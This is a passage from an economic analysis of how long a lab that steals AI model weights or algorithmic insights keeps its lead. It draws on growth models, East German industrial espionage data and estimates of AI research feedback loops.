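The stolen model also stops giving the thief an advantage once the thief would have had an equally good one without stealing it. Suppose this happens after T years. Until then, the lead grows just as it does when m is constant. After that, the thief has no more research labour than it would have had without the theft, so both paths gain the same amount of A^β each year. The gap between them stays fixed while A^β itself grows at the rate λn, so the proportional lead in A^β shrinks at that rate:

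(A with the theft / A without it)^β = 1 + (M−1)(1 − e^(−λnT)) e^(−λn(t−T))

In the example, λn is 0.43, so the lead in A^β halves every 1.6 years. The table shows the thief's technology level as a multiple of its no-theft level, for a step ratio of 5. The first two rows use the four-month lag of open models and the seven-month average lag of Chinese models.

| Time until the thief would have had an equal model | Lead at that time | One year later | Three years later |
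|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.09 |
| 7 months | 1.62 | 1.39 | 1.16 |
| 1 year | 2.05 | 1.64 | 1.25 |
| 2 years | 2.93 | 2.14 | 1.43 |

The formula assumes that the thief's own models would have arrived as part of its ordinary growth in research labour. If the thief would instead have developed an equal model that multiplied its labour fivefold in one step, progress on the no-theft path would speed up at that point, and the thief's lead would shrink faster. With a head start of one year, the lead would fall from 2.05 to 1.43 in the following year, compared with 1.64 in the table.

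### Stealing ideas instead of workers

A thief could instead take the victim's methods and no AI labour at all. Its technology level then jumps by a factor j on the day of the theft, while its research labour stays the same. All later research adds as much to A^β as it would have done anyway:

A(t)^β = A(0)^β [j^β + e^(λnt) − 1]

(A with the theft / A without it)^β = 1 + (j^β − 1)e^(−λnt)

The lead is largest on the first day and then shrinks to zero. Growth falls immediately from g* to g*/j^β, because the thief has the same researchers as before but new ideas are now harder to find. If the stolen methods make its software five times as good (j = 5), growth drops from 0.86 to 0.38 a year and then slowly recovers.

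The next table compares this case with the others for λ = β = 0.5 and n = 0.86. Each figure is the thief's technology level as a multiple of what it would have been without the theft.

| Years after the theft | Stolen workforce grows at 0.86 a year | Stolen workforce stays at 4,000 | Thief would have had an equal model after one year | Stolen ideas worth a fivefold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
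| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 2.05 | 1.72 | 2.05 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 2.93 | 1.85 | 1.64 | 2.32 |
| 5 | 4.38 | 1.36 | 1.16 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 4.93 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

For the first 1.6 years, stolen ideas help the thief more than a stolen workforce that keeps pace, but after that the workforce helps more. A thief that took both would gain a fivefold lead on the first day and keep it. Its growth rate wouldn't change, because the extra labour would exactly offset the greater difficulty of research. In effect, the thief would move 1.9 years forward along its own path.

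A fivefold gain from ideas alone is a high estimate, though, because the thief benefits only from those of the victim's ideas that it doesn't already have. If the thief is seven months behind on the same growth path, the victim's software is about 1.65 times as good, so j can't be more than 1.65. Taking all of the victim's methods would let the thief catch up immediately. But the victim would still have 1.65 times as much research labour, so the thief would be about two months behind after one year, four months behind after two years and six months behind after five years.

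### Why weights can contain both

Stealing a model's weights can provide both labour and ideas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares these two gains from theft. It defines algorithmic insights as the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a model's architecture or ways of running it more efficiently.

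Someone who has the weights can run the model immediately, without doing any more research, and can adapt it with further training. If we count the stolen model as part of the thief's software, the thief's technology level rises on the first day. But that rise reflects the quality of one finished model, and the thief can't necessarily train the next one. An insight, by contrast, gives what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a "generative advantage", because the thief can apply it to successive generations of models.

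They add that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. Banerjee thinks weights reveal little beyond the architecture. Either way, the weights hold only part of what the victim knows. The rest is in code, internal documents, conversations and researchers' heads, and some of it is easy to pass on. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which modern language models are built on, could leak through an overheard phone call.

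Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't estimate what any particular insight is worth, so their work gives no value for j, but they explain why that value would vary. An insight may work on many kinds of model or only on one, and it loses its special value once other developers find it or something better replaces it. They think some innovations give an advantage for only a few weeks and others for years. An insight is also of little direct use to a thief without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, although such a thief could sell it.

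An example from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues seems to conflict with the growth model, in which the lead fades. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an AI model on people's judgements of its answers. They say that anyone who had stolen this method before its publication would have had an advantage that compounded with every new AI model.

The method would have improved every later model, but the thief would have had it anyway once it was published. The thief's remaining lead would have been only the extra progress made before publication. To keep compounding that advantage, the thief would have had to turn the early progress into something else, such as more money for chips and staff.

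### East Germany's stolen technology

The best evidence on how much a thief gains from stolen knowledge comes from the Cold War. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (American Economic Review), Glitz and Meyersson (2020) measured how East German industrial espionage affected productivity between 1970 and 1989. The Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, kept a database of the scientific and technical information its informants sent from the West, and the database survived the fall of the regime.

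In an earlier working paper version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) explain that the Stasi recorded each item's date and source, along with keywords describing its content. The economists used the keywords to match 151,627 items to 16 industrial sectors. About two thirds of these items concerned computers and electronics.

They measured success by total factor productivity, which is how much a sector produces from a given amount of labour and capital. For each sector, they compared the flow of stolen information over three years with the change in the productivity gap between West and East Germany over the next three. They controlled for patent applications in both countries, the initial size of the gap, lasting differences between sectors, and events that affected all sectors at once.

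In the working paper's main estimate, a sector that received 1.4 more items per million euros of output, a typical amount of variation, narrowed the gap by 6.9 log points more over three years. Spies might have concentrated on sectors that were about to fall behind or catch up, so Glitz and Meyersson tried two ways of isolating changes that the Stasi hadn't planned. One relied on informants already active in 1970, and the other on productive informants who stopped reporting. Both gave larger estimates, but the differences were not statistically significant.

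They also found that East German spying did not appear to help 18 other developed countries that never received the information, which makes it less likely that the result reflects a general pattern in West German productivity.

Glitz and Meyersson conclude in the published article that East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower by the end of the Cold War without the spying. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) expresses this as a productivity gain of about 15 percent and reports a benefit of roughly 10 billion euros a year. The working paper had found an effect of only about 6 percent, so the size depends a good deal on the estimation method.

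Even in electronics, where the spying was most intense, East Germany fell further behind West Germany, though it would have fallen much further without the stolen technology. The working paper estimates that West German productivity in this sector was 376 percent higher than East Germany's in 1972 and 416 percent higher in 1989. Without the spying, the 1989 figure would have been an estimated 562 percent.

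### The effect on East Germany's own research

The spying also seems to have displaced East German research. In the working paper, the same increase of 1.4 items per million euros was associated with about 0.16 fewer patent applications per million euros over the next three years, compared with an average of 0.31. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, but the Stasi estimated that its work had saved the economy about 75 million marks in research spending.

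Glitz and Meyersson estimate that if East Germany had responded to a lack of stolen technology by doing more research of its own, the extra research would have made up for about a quarter of the lost productivity.

The historian Kristie Macrakis, who spent more than a decade studying Stasi databases, has argued that the espionage was ultimately a failure, although her university, Georgia Tech, quotes her as welcoming the study because it put numbers on her own findings. A news report reposted by OODA Loop gives her reasons. East Germany successfully copied IBM's leading mainframe computer of the 1960s, but by the 1980s advanced chips required far more spying and smuggled equipment, and easy access to secrets had discouraged investment in research. In the same report, Meyersson calls espionage "a way to keep up" and says it can't make a country a world leader.

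The two views are compatible, because spying can raise productivity above what it would have been and still leave the thief dependent on the victim for the next advance. East Germany's attempt to copy a memory chip shows how slow spying could be. Carl Zeiss Jena, an optics and electronics firm, asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit chip in November 1986. Informants delivered relevant material about a year and a half later, between May and September 1988.

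### From stolen documents to stolen labour

The East German results support the prediction that a lead from stolen ideas fades. In the working paper, sectors that began a three-year period with higher productivity grew more slowly during it, enough to remove about half of any earlier gain. Without new secrets, about half of the remaining gain would disappear every three years.

The idea production function can't account for all of this. If research labour in the wider economy grows at 4 percent a year and λ is 1, a lead from stolen ideas should take about 17 years to halve. East German sectors that were further behind probably found it easier to catch up because they had more Western technology to learn from, an effect the equation leaves out. Errors in the productivity figures could also make gains appear to fade faster than they did. Still, an AI laboratory might lose its lead faster than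 the growth model predicts if it could have read about the stolen method a few months later.

The East German evidence doesn't show how fast the gain from stolen labour would fade. A stolen document contains a result that somebody in the West had already found, and the Stasi needed more than 8,000 new items a year to sustain the benefits. Copies of a research-automating model can keep producing results, including ones the victim hasn't found, for as long as the thief has chips to run them. Whether the lead lasts then depends on how fast the thief can add copies, and the East German records contain no parallel to that.

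The thief's expertise matters in both cases. Glitz and Meyersson found by far the largest effect in the sectors whose productivity was closest to West Germany's, and no statistically detectable effect in those furthest behind. They suggest that engineers in the more advanced sectors were better able to use what the spies brought. An AI laboratory would likewise need skilled staff to get the most out of a stolen model.

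The average value of thousands of ordinary stolen documents is a poor guide to the value of a stolen frontier model, which would be a single exceptional item. Very few of the items the Stasi graded received its top mark, but these had by far the largest estimated effect per item. The grades predicted effects imperfectly, since low-value items also seemed to help more than average ones.

Displacing the thief's own research could matter even more when the thief steals labour. Suppose the theft multiplies the thief's research labour by five, but the thief then relies on the stolen model and lets its total research labour grow at 0.43 a year instead of 0.86. With λ at 0.5, the thief would fall back to its no-theft path after about 5.8 years and remain behind it from then on.

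## When the boost would not fade

In every case so far, the thief's growth eventually falls back. This assumes that better software doesn't add to the thief's research labour and that β is above zero, so progress gets harder as A rises. If either assumption is wrong, the theft could raise the thief's growth rate for much longer, or permanently.

### Software that adds researchers

The thief's copies run on software that the thief is trying to improve. Doubling the software's efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many copies, which could then improve the software further. Chan and colleagues point out that once AI does all the research, even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand the automated workforce 100-fold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow by that much.

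To include this feedback in the idea production function, write research labour as:

R = B A^η

B is what the thief's people and chips would contribute if the software stayed the same, and η is the percentage rise in research labour from a 1 percent rise in A. Substituting this for R gives:

dA/dt = δ B^λ A^(1−(β−λη))

This is the original equation with B in place of R and β−λη in place of β. As long as β−λη is positive, the earlier formulas for the burst still hold with these substitutions, where n is now the growth of B.

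Ord makes the same substitution for a laboratory where AI does all of the research, so η is 1. If people do some of the work, η is lower. In the example, AI supplies 4,000 of the thief's 5,000 effective researchers. Improving the software by 1 percent adds the equivalent of 40 researchers, or 0.8 percent of the total, so η is 0.8. If the stolen model can do only half of the tasks, Tadepalli's formula for research capacity implies an η of about 0.29. η would fall further as the copies improved, because the tasks left to people would increasingly limit the research.

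With feedback, the long-run gain in the thief's technology level becomes:

long-run gain = m^(λ/(β−λη)) = m^((λ/β) / (1−λη/β))

The feedback therefore multiplies the old exponent, λ/β, by 1/(1−λη/β). If λη/β is 0.5, the exponent doubles. The long-run gain for the thief with a step ratio of 5 and λ equal to β then rises from 5-fold to 25-fold.

We can also get the 25-fold gain by following the improvements round by round. The stolen labour eventually makes the software 5 times as good. With η at 0.5, this adds enough labour to improve the software another 2.24-fold, which leads to a further 1.5-fold improvement, then a 1.22-fold one, and so on. Multiplying these gains gives 25. The total is finite because each round adds less than the one before, so the theft still has only a level effect.

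Feedback also makes the burst last longer if we hold the thief's earlier growth fixed. Suppose the thief's software and total research labour both grew at 0.86 a year before the theft. If η was 0.5, better software accounted for half of the growth in labour, and new people and chips for the other half. B therefore grew at 0.43 a year, and the theft gains the thief 3.7 years instead of 1.9.

The table shows how the gain depends on λη/β when the step ratio is 5 and λ and β are both 0.5. Growth before the theft is 0.86 in every row.

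| λη/β | Long-run gain in A | Excess growth halves after | Time gained in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.86 years | 1.9 years |
| 0.25 | 8.5 | 1.1 years | 2.5 years |
| 0.5 | 25 | 1.7 years | 3.7 years |
| 0.75 | 625 | 3.4 years | 7.5 years |
| 0.9 | 9.8 million | 8.6 years | 19 years |

The last two rows show that the difference between a level effect and a growth effect matters less as λη/β approaches 1. They are not realistic forecasts, because the equation would probably stop holding long before the software improved that much.

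The table assumes that the thief's research had the same feedback before the theft as after it. In the example, however, the thief's 1,000 original researchers were all people, so η was zero until the theft introduced the feedback. Even below the threshold, this feedback raises the long-run growth rate from λn/β, the rate if the thief never gets AI researchers, to λn/(β−λη). If the thief would soon have had an equally good model anyway, its growth advantage lasts only until then.

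### At and above the threshold

If λη equals β, the long-run gain has no finite value and there is no level effect. The example is at this threshold if we include feedback with η = 1, because λ and β are both 0.5. We chose those values for convenience, so they are not evidence that a real laboratory would be at the threshold. But the fading of the burst in the example depends on leaving this feedback out.

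At the threshold, β−λη is zero, so each round of improvement adds as much as the last and the equation has the same form as Romer's. If the thief's people and chips stay constant, its growth jumps from 0.86 to 1.92 and stays there. After two years, its technology level is 8.4 times what it would have been without the theft, compared with 2.5 times for a constant research force without feedback. If the thief keeps adding people or chips, growth keeps rising and does not return to its old rate.

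If λη is greater than β, growth speeds up even with constant people and chips. The equation then implies that A becomes infinite after a finite time:

time until A becomes infinite = 1/((λη−β)g)

The initial growth rate is g. If β is 0.4 instead of 0.5 and η is 1, a laboratory with an initial growth rate of 0.86 reaches this point after 11.6 years. The theft multiplies the initial growth rate by 2.24, which shortens the time to 5.2 years.

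Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes A would really become infinite, and expects such models to stop matching reality before then. The models may still describe an earlier period of accelerating progress. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI did all the research and the returns to software research, r, stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

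When η is 1, λη/β equals r. Published central estimates of r range from 0.83 to 1.89, so some are below the threshold and some are above it.

### How strong the feedback is

Tadepalli asks whether progress would keep accelerating in a laboratory with a fixed number of people and chips. This requires efficiency to rise fast enough (λη > β) and the share of tasks that only people can do to shrink fast enough. If that share shrinks too slowly, those tasks will eventually hold back the research however many copies of the model the chips can run. Faster progress on one requirement can't make up for slow progress on the other. For example, a model that learns new tasks without becoming more efficient only spreads the same amount of AI labour more thinly.

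Tadepalli calculates a return to research for each condition, and both returns have to be above 1. The return for efficiency is the r of 1.07. The return for capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023.

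Tadepalli converts the time horizon into a share of research work by fitting a curve to the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests. The curve implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. Tadepalli counts only the 46 percent of horizon growth that an earlier study attributes to software, and gets a return for capability of 3.45. This estimate assumes that the curve also describes tasks longer than those tested, and that real AI research has a similar mix of tasks.

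Both returns are very uncertain, so Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. Only efficiency fell short in 37 percent, only capability in 7 percent, and both in the remaining 7 percent.

Tadepalli cautions that 49 percent is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration, because the ranges were chosen to span the published evidence and the data describe past AI development. The simulations are more useful for identifying which estimate matters most. In the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, none led to acceleration, compared with 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest.

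The lower of the two returns has a median of 0.99. In Tadepalli's model, each doubling of cumulative research eventually multiplies the growth rate by 2^(r−1), where r is now the lower return. If r is 0.99, the growth rate falls by less than 1 percent per doubling, so the thief's burst would fade too slowly for anyone to notice. If r is 0.44, the bottom of the 95 percent interval, the growth rate falls by about a third per doubling.

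Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate how strong the feedback has been recently. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. In their calculation, raising the index by one point without more training compute requires algorithms that are about 15 percent better, which requires about 15 percent more research effort. A model that scores one point higher therefore sustains the acceleration only if it adds at least 15 percent to research effort.

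Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each point adds to productivity by comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. If AI now makes Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as the staff reported, each of the 16 points added about 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback has been too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration over this period, especially as they think the fourfold figure is too high.

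Feedback below the threshold can still matter a great deal to a thief. On these figures, λη/β is about 56 percent of the threshold value of 1. A step ratio of 5 would then give the thief a long-run gain of about 40-fold instead of 5-fold. If the true productivity gain at Anthropic were only twofold, λη/β would be 0.28 and the long-run gain would be about 9-fold.

The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year of rapid change, and Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is probably rising. If the last 8 of the 16 points had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of them would have added about 19 percent, which is above the threshold.

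The calculation also leaves out money. A better model can earn more revenue, which pays for the chips and data needed to make a still better one. A thief could benefit in the same way by selling services based on the stolen model, but only if it could buy the chips.

### A simulation of fully automated research

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought simulate a laboratory after AI has taken over all of its research. They hold the number of chips constant and let AI research labour rise in proportion to software quality. After an initial jump in speed, each doubling of software quality takes 2^(p(1/r−1)) times as long as the one before. The parameter p measures how much extra labour speeds up research when the number of chips for experiments is fixed.

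With p at 0.3, each doubling takes about 3 percent less time than the last if r is 1.2, and about 5 percent more if r is 0.8. Even after ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, the next doubling would take about 30 percent less time than the first if r is 1.2, and about 70 percent more if r is 0.8. Whether r is slightly above or slightly below 1 therefore matters less at first than the size of the initial jump.

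The simulation also caps how good software can become, somewhere between a million and 10^16 times better than at the start. The value of r falls with each doubling and reaches zero at the cap, so even a run that starts with accelerating progress eventually slows down.

The table shows how likely Forethought thinks it is that the acceleration would compress several years of AI progress into a short time.

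| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

These are years of total AI progress, about half of which has recently come from more computing power. With the chips fixed, all progress has to come from software, so three years of AI progress means six years of software progress. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the specific numbers. The distance to the ceiling is especially uncertain.

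The simulation's results favour acceleration more than those of Cunningham and colleagues. The two are compatible because Cunningham and colleagues measure the effect of models when people still do much of the research, while Forethought assumes that AI does all of it. Which estimate applies to the thief depends on how much of the research the stolen model can do.

A ceiling would also make the thief's gain temporary, because the thief would eventually reach the same ceiling without the theft. Until then, its software could be thousands of times better than it would otherwise have been.

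### Why more labour does not strengthen the feedback

The feedback is stronger if each software improvement does more to speed up later research. Having more researchers is not enough. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes this feedback with a reproduction number like those used for epidemics. A small improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle if the number is above 1, and its effects shrink from one cycle to the next if the number is below 1.

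The reproduction number depends on how much better AI raises the productivity of later research, how much of that increase remains after testing and deployment, and how quickly further progress gets harder. Burtsev finds that in the simplest version of the model, the amount of research done each year doesn't affect this number, because more research speeds up both the useful feedback and the exhaustion of easy ideas. A laboratory can therefore make rapid progress while below the threshold, or be above it before anyone can see the acceleration.

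The idea production function gives the same result. The theft multiplies B by m, but neither B nor m appears in β−λη. If the thief already relies on AI researchers, five times as much research labour doesn't take it across the threshold. The stolen model can take it across only by raising η, for example by doing tasks that previously needed people.

Even above the threshold, the thief has to wait for each improvement to reach the next version of its AI researchers. Burtsev shows that this delay limits how fast the feedback can amplify an improvement. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and a development cycle takes six months, an improvement can grow at most 1.5-fold per cycle, or 2.25-fold a year, however many researchers the thief has.

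Burtsev also extends the model to several laboratories that learn from each other. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and improvements at each one also add 0.4 to the other. Their combined number is 1.1, so progress can amplify itself across the pair, though it could not at either laboratory alone. If one laboratory steals from the other and gives nothing back, the combined number stays at 0.7, because the victim's improvements help the thief but the thief's improvements don't help the victim. That could change if the thief published its research or released its models, because the victim could then build on them.

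### How long one round takes

Ord calls the time one round of improvement takes the "generation time". It might be seconds for a change to the program that surrounds a model, months for a better way of training it and decades for a new method of making chips. The idea production function leaves out these waits and represents progress as continuous.

With discrete rounds, A can become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds keep shortening quickly enough. If the first takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into four years. If no round can take less than three months, only five fit into those four years. The software might improve enormously in each round, but A would still be finite at the end.

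Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely. One plausible outcome is that growth accelerates as AI shortens the generation time, then stays at a much higher rate, and finally slows as the software approaches a ceiling. Long training runs are one obvious reason for a minimum, and Chan and colleagues find it unclear how far developers can get around them.

A minimum generation time could bring back the level effect. Suppose the shortest possible round takes three months and doubles software quality, with or without the theft. The stolen model lets the thief reach this maximum speed sooner. But once the thief would have reached that speed without the theft, its lead stops growing and stays at a fixed number of years.

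The acceleration could also end earlier if AI can improve only part of the software. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that needs two processes, only one of which AI speeds up. As the cost of that process falls towards zero, the other process accounts for nearly all the remaining cost, and progress stalls. Some parts also have little room to improve. Code that already uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

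### Growth models without a fade

The boost would also not fade under Romer's growth model, in which, unlike in Jones's, β is zero even without feedback. The main evidence against Romer's model is that growth has not sped up as research effort has risen.

Schumpeterian models can explain that evidence without assuming that ideas get harder to find. They take their name from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who described growth as a process in which new products displace old ones. In the versions that compete with Jones's model, the number of product lines rises as the economy grows, and each line needs its own research:

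g = δ (R/Q)^λ

If research labour and the number of product lines both double, each line gets as much research as before and growth stays the same. Growth depends on research intensity, which economists usually measure as research spending relative to the size of the economy. A country can keep growing at a steady rate by devoting a constant share of its resources to research.

For the thief, Q could be the number of separate products or kinds of model it develops. If the theft multiplies its research labour by 5 and the thief keeps working on the same products, growth rises from 0.86 to 1.92 while research intensity stays that high. If it expands to five times as many products after a year, growth falls back to 0.86. Its software would still be 2.9 times as good as without the theft, and this gain would last because nothing in the model makes later improvements harder.

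*Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D* (Ha and Howitt, 2007) tested the two kinds of model on American data from the second half of the twentieth century. Jones's model predicts that productivity growth will eventually slow if research labour grows more slowly, whereas the Schumpeterian model predicts steady growth as long as research intensity is steady. Growth in research labour slowed substantially over the period, but productivity growth did not slow to match. The paper's cointegration tests, which check whether variables that drift over time keep a stable relationship, also favoured the Schumpeterian model.

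Madsen (2008), in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian Growth Models*, ran similar tests for a group of industrialised countries and also found more support for the Schumpeterian model, so the result doesn't depend only on the American data.

Jones's growth accounting offers another explanation of the American record. If longer schooling and a rising share of people in research kept growth above its long-run rate, growth need not have fallen as soon as research labour grew more slowly. In his model, growth can take decades to return to that rate, so 50 years of data are a weak test of the long run.

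But Jones's accounting can't show that the Schumpeterian model is wrong, because it assumes his own model to divide growth into temporary and permanent parts. It shows only that his model can be consistent with steady growth. Ha and Howitt, and also Madsen, at least test the two models against each other.

Computer chips are better evidence for Jones. A growing number of products elsewhere in the economy can't explain why doubling transistor density came to require 18 times as much research effort. A laboratory that works mainly on one family of AI models is probably more like the chip industry than like a whole country. This makes a permanent growth effect from Romer's or the Schumpeterian mechanism less likely, but AI software could still have a much smaller β than chips or the whole economy.

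### Why a small β looks like zero

A β slightly above zero and a β of exactly zero have very different long-run implications, but they are hard to tell apart over a few years. With a constant research force, growth is proportional to A^(−β), so it halves only once A has risen by a factor of 2^(1/β). That takes a fourfold improvement in the software if β is 0.5, and about a millionfold improvement if β is 0.05.

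The table shows the thief's growth rate after a theft with a step ratio of 5. The thief's research labour is constant apart from the theft, λ is 0.5, and growth before the theft is 0.86.

| β | Just after the theft | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years | Rise in A before growth halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.92 | 1.92 | 1.92 | 1.92 | never halves |
| 0.05 | 1.92 | 1.75 | 1.49 | 0.98 | about a million |
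| 0.1 | 1.92 | 1.61 | 1.22 | 0.66 | about 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.92 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 4 |

After one year, growth is only about 9 percent lower with a β of 0.05 than with a β of zero. Published estimates of yearly progress in AI algorithms differ by far more than that, so the two cases would be hard to tell apart. The same problem arises just below the feedback threshold, because growth then depends on β−λη. A laboratory with a β of 0.5 and a λη of 0.45 would have the growth rates in the second row.

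In the wider economy, the fade can be hard to see even if β is large, because technology improves slowly. With β at 3 and growth starting at 1 percent a year, growth would take 33 years to halve if the research force stayed constant. This helps explain why economists can still disagree about the right model after studying decades of data.

AI software improves much faster, so a few years might be enough to rule out a β as high as 0.5, if we also knew how the thief's research labour was changing. A fall in growth alone wouldn't be enough, because the thief might have run short of chips for experiments or of people to check the copies' work.
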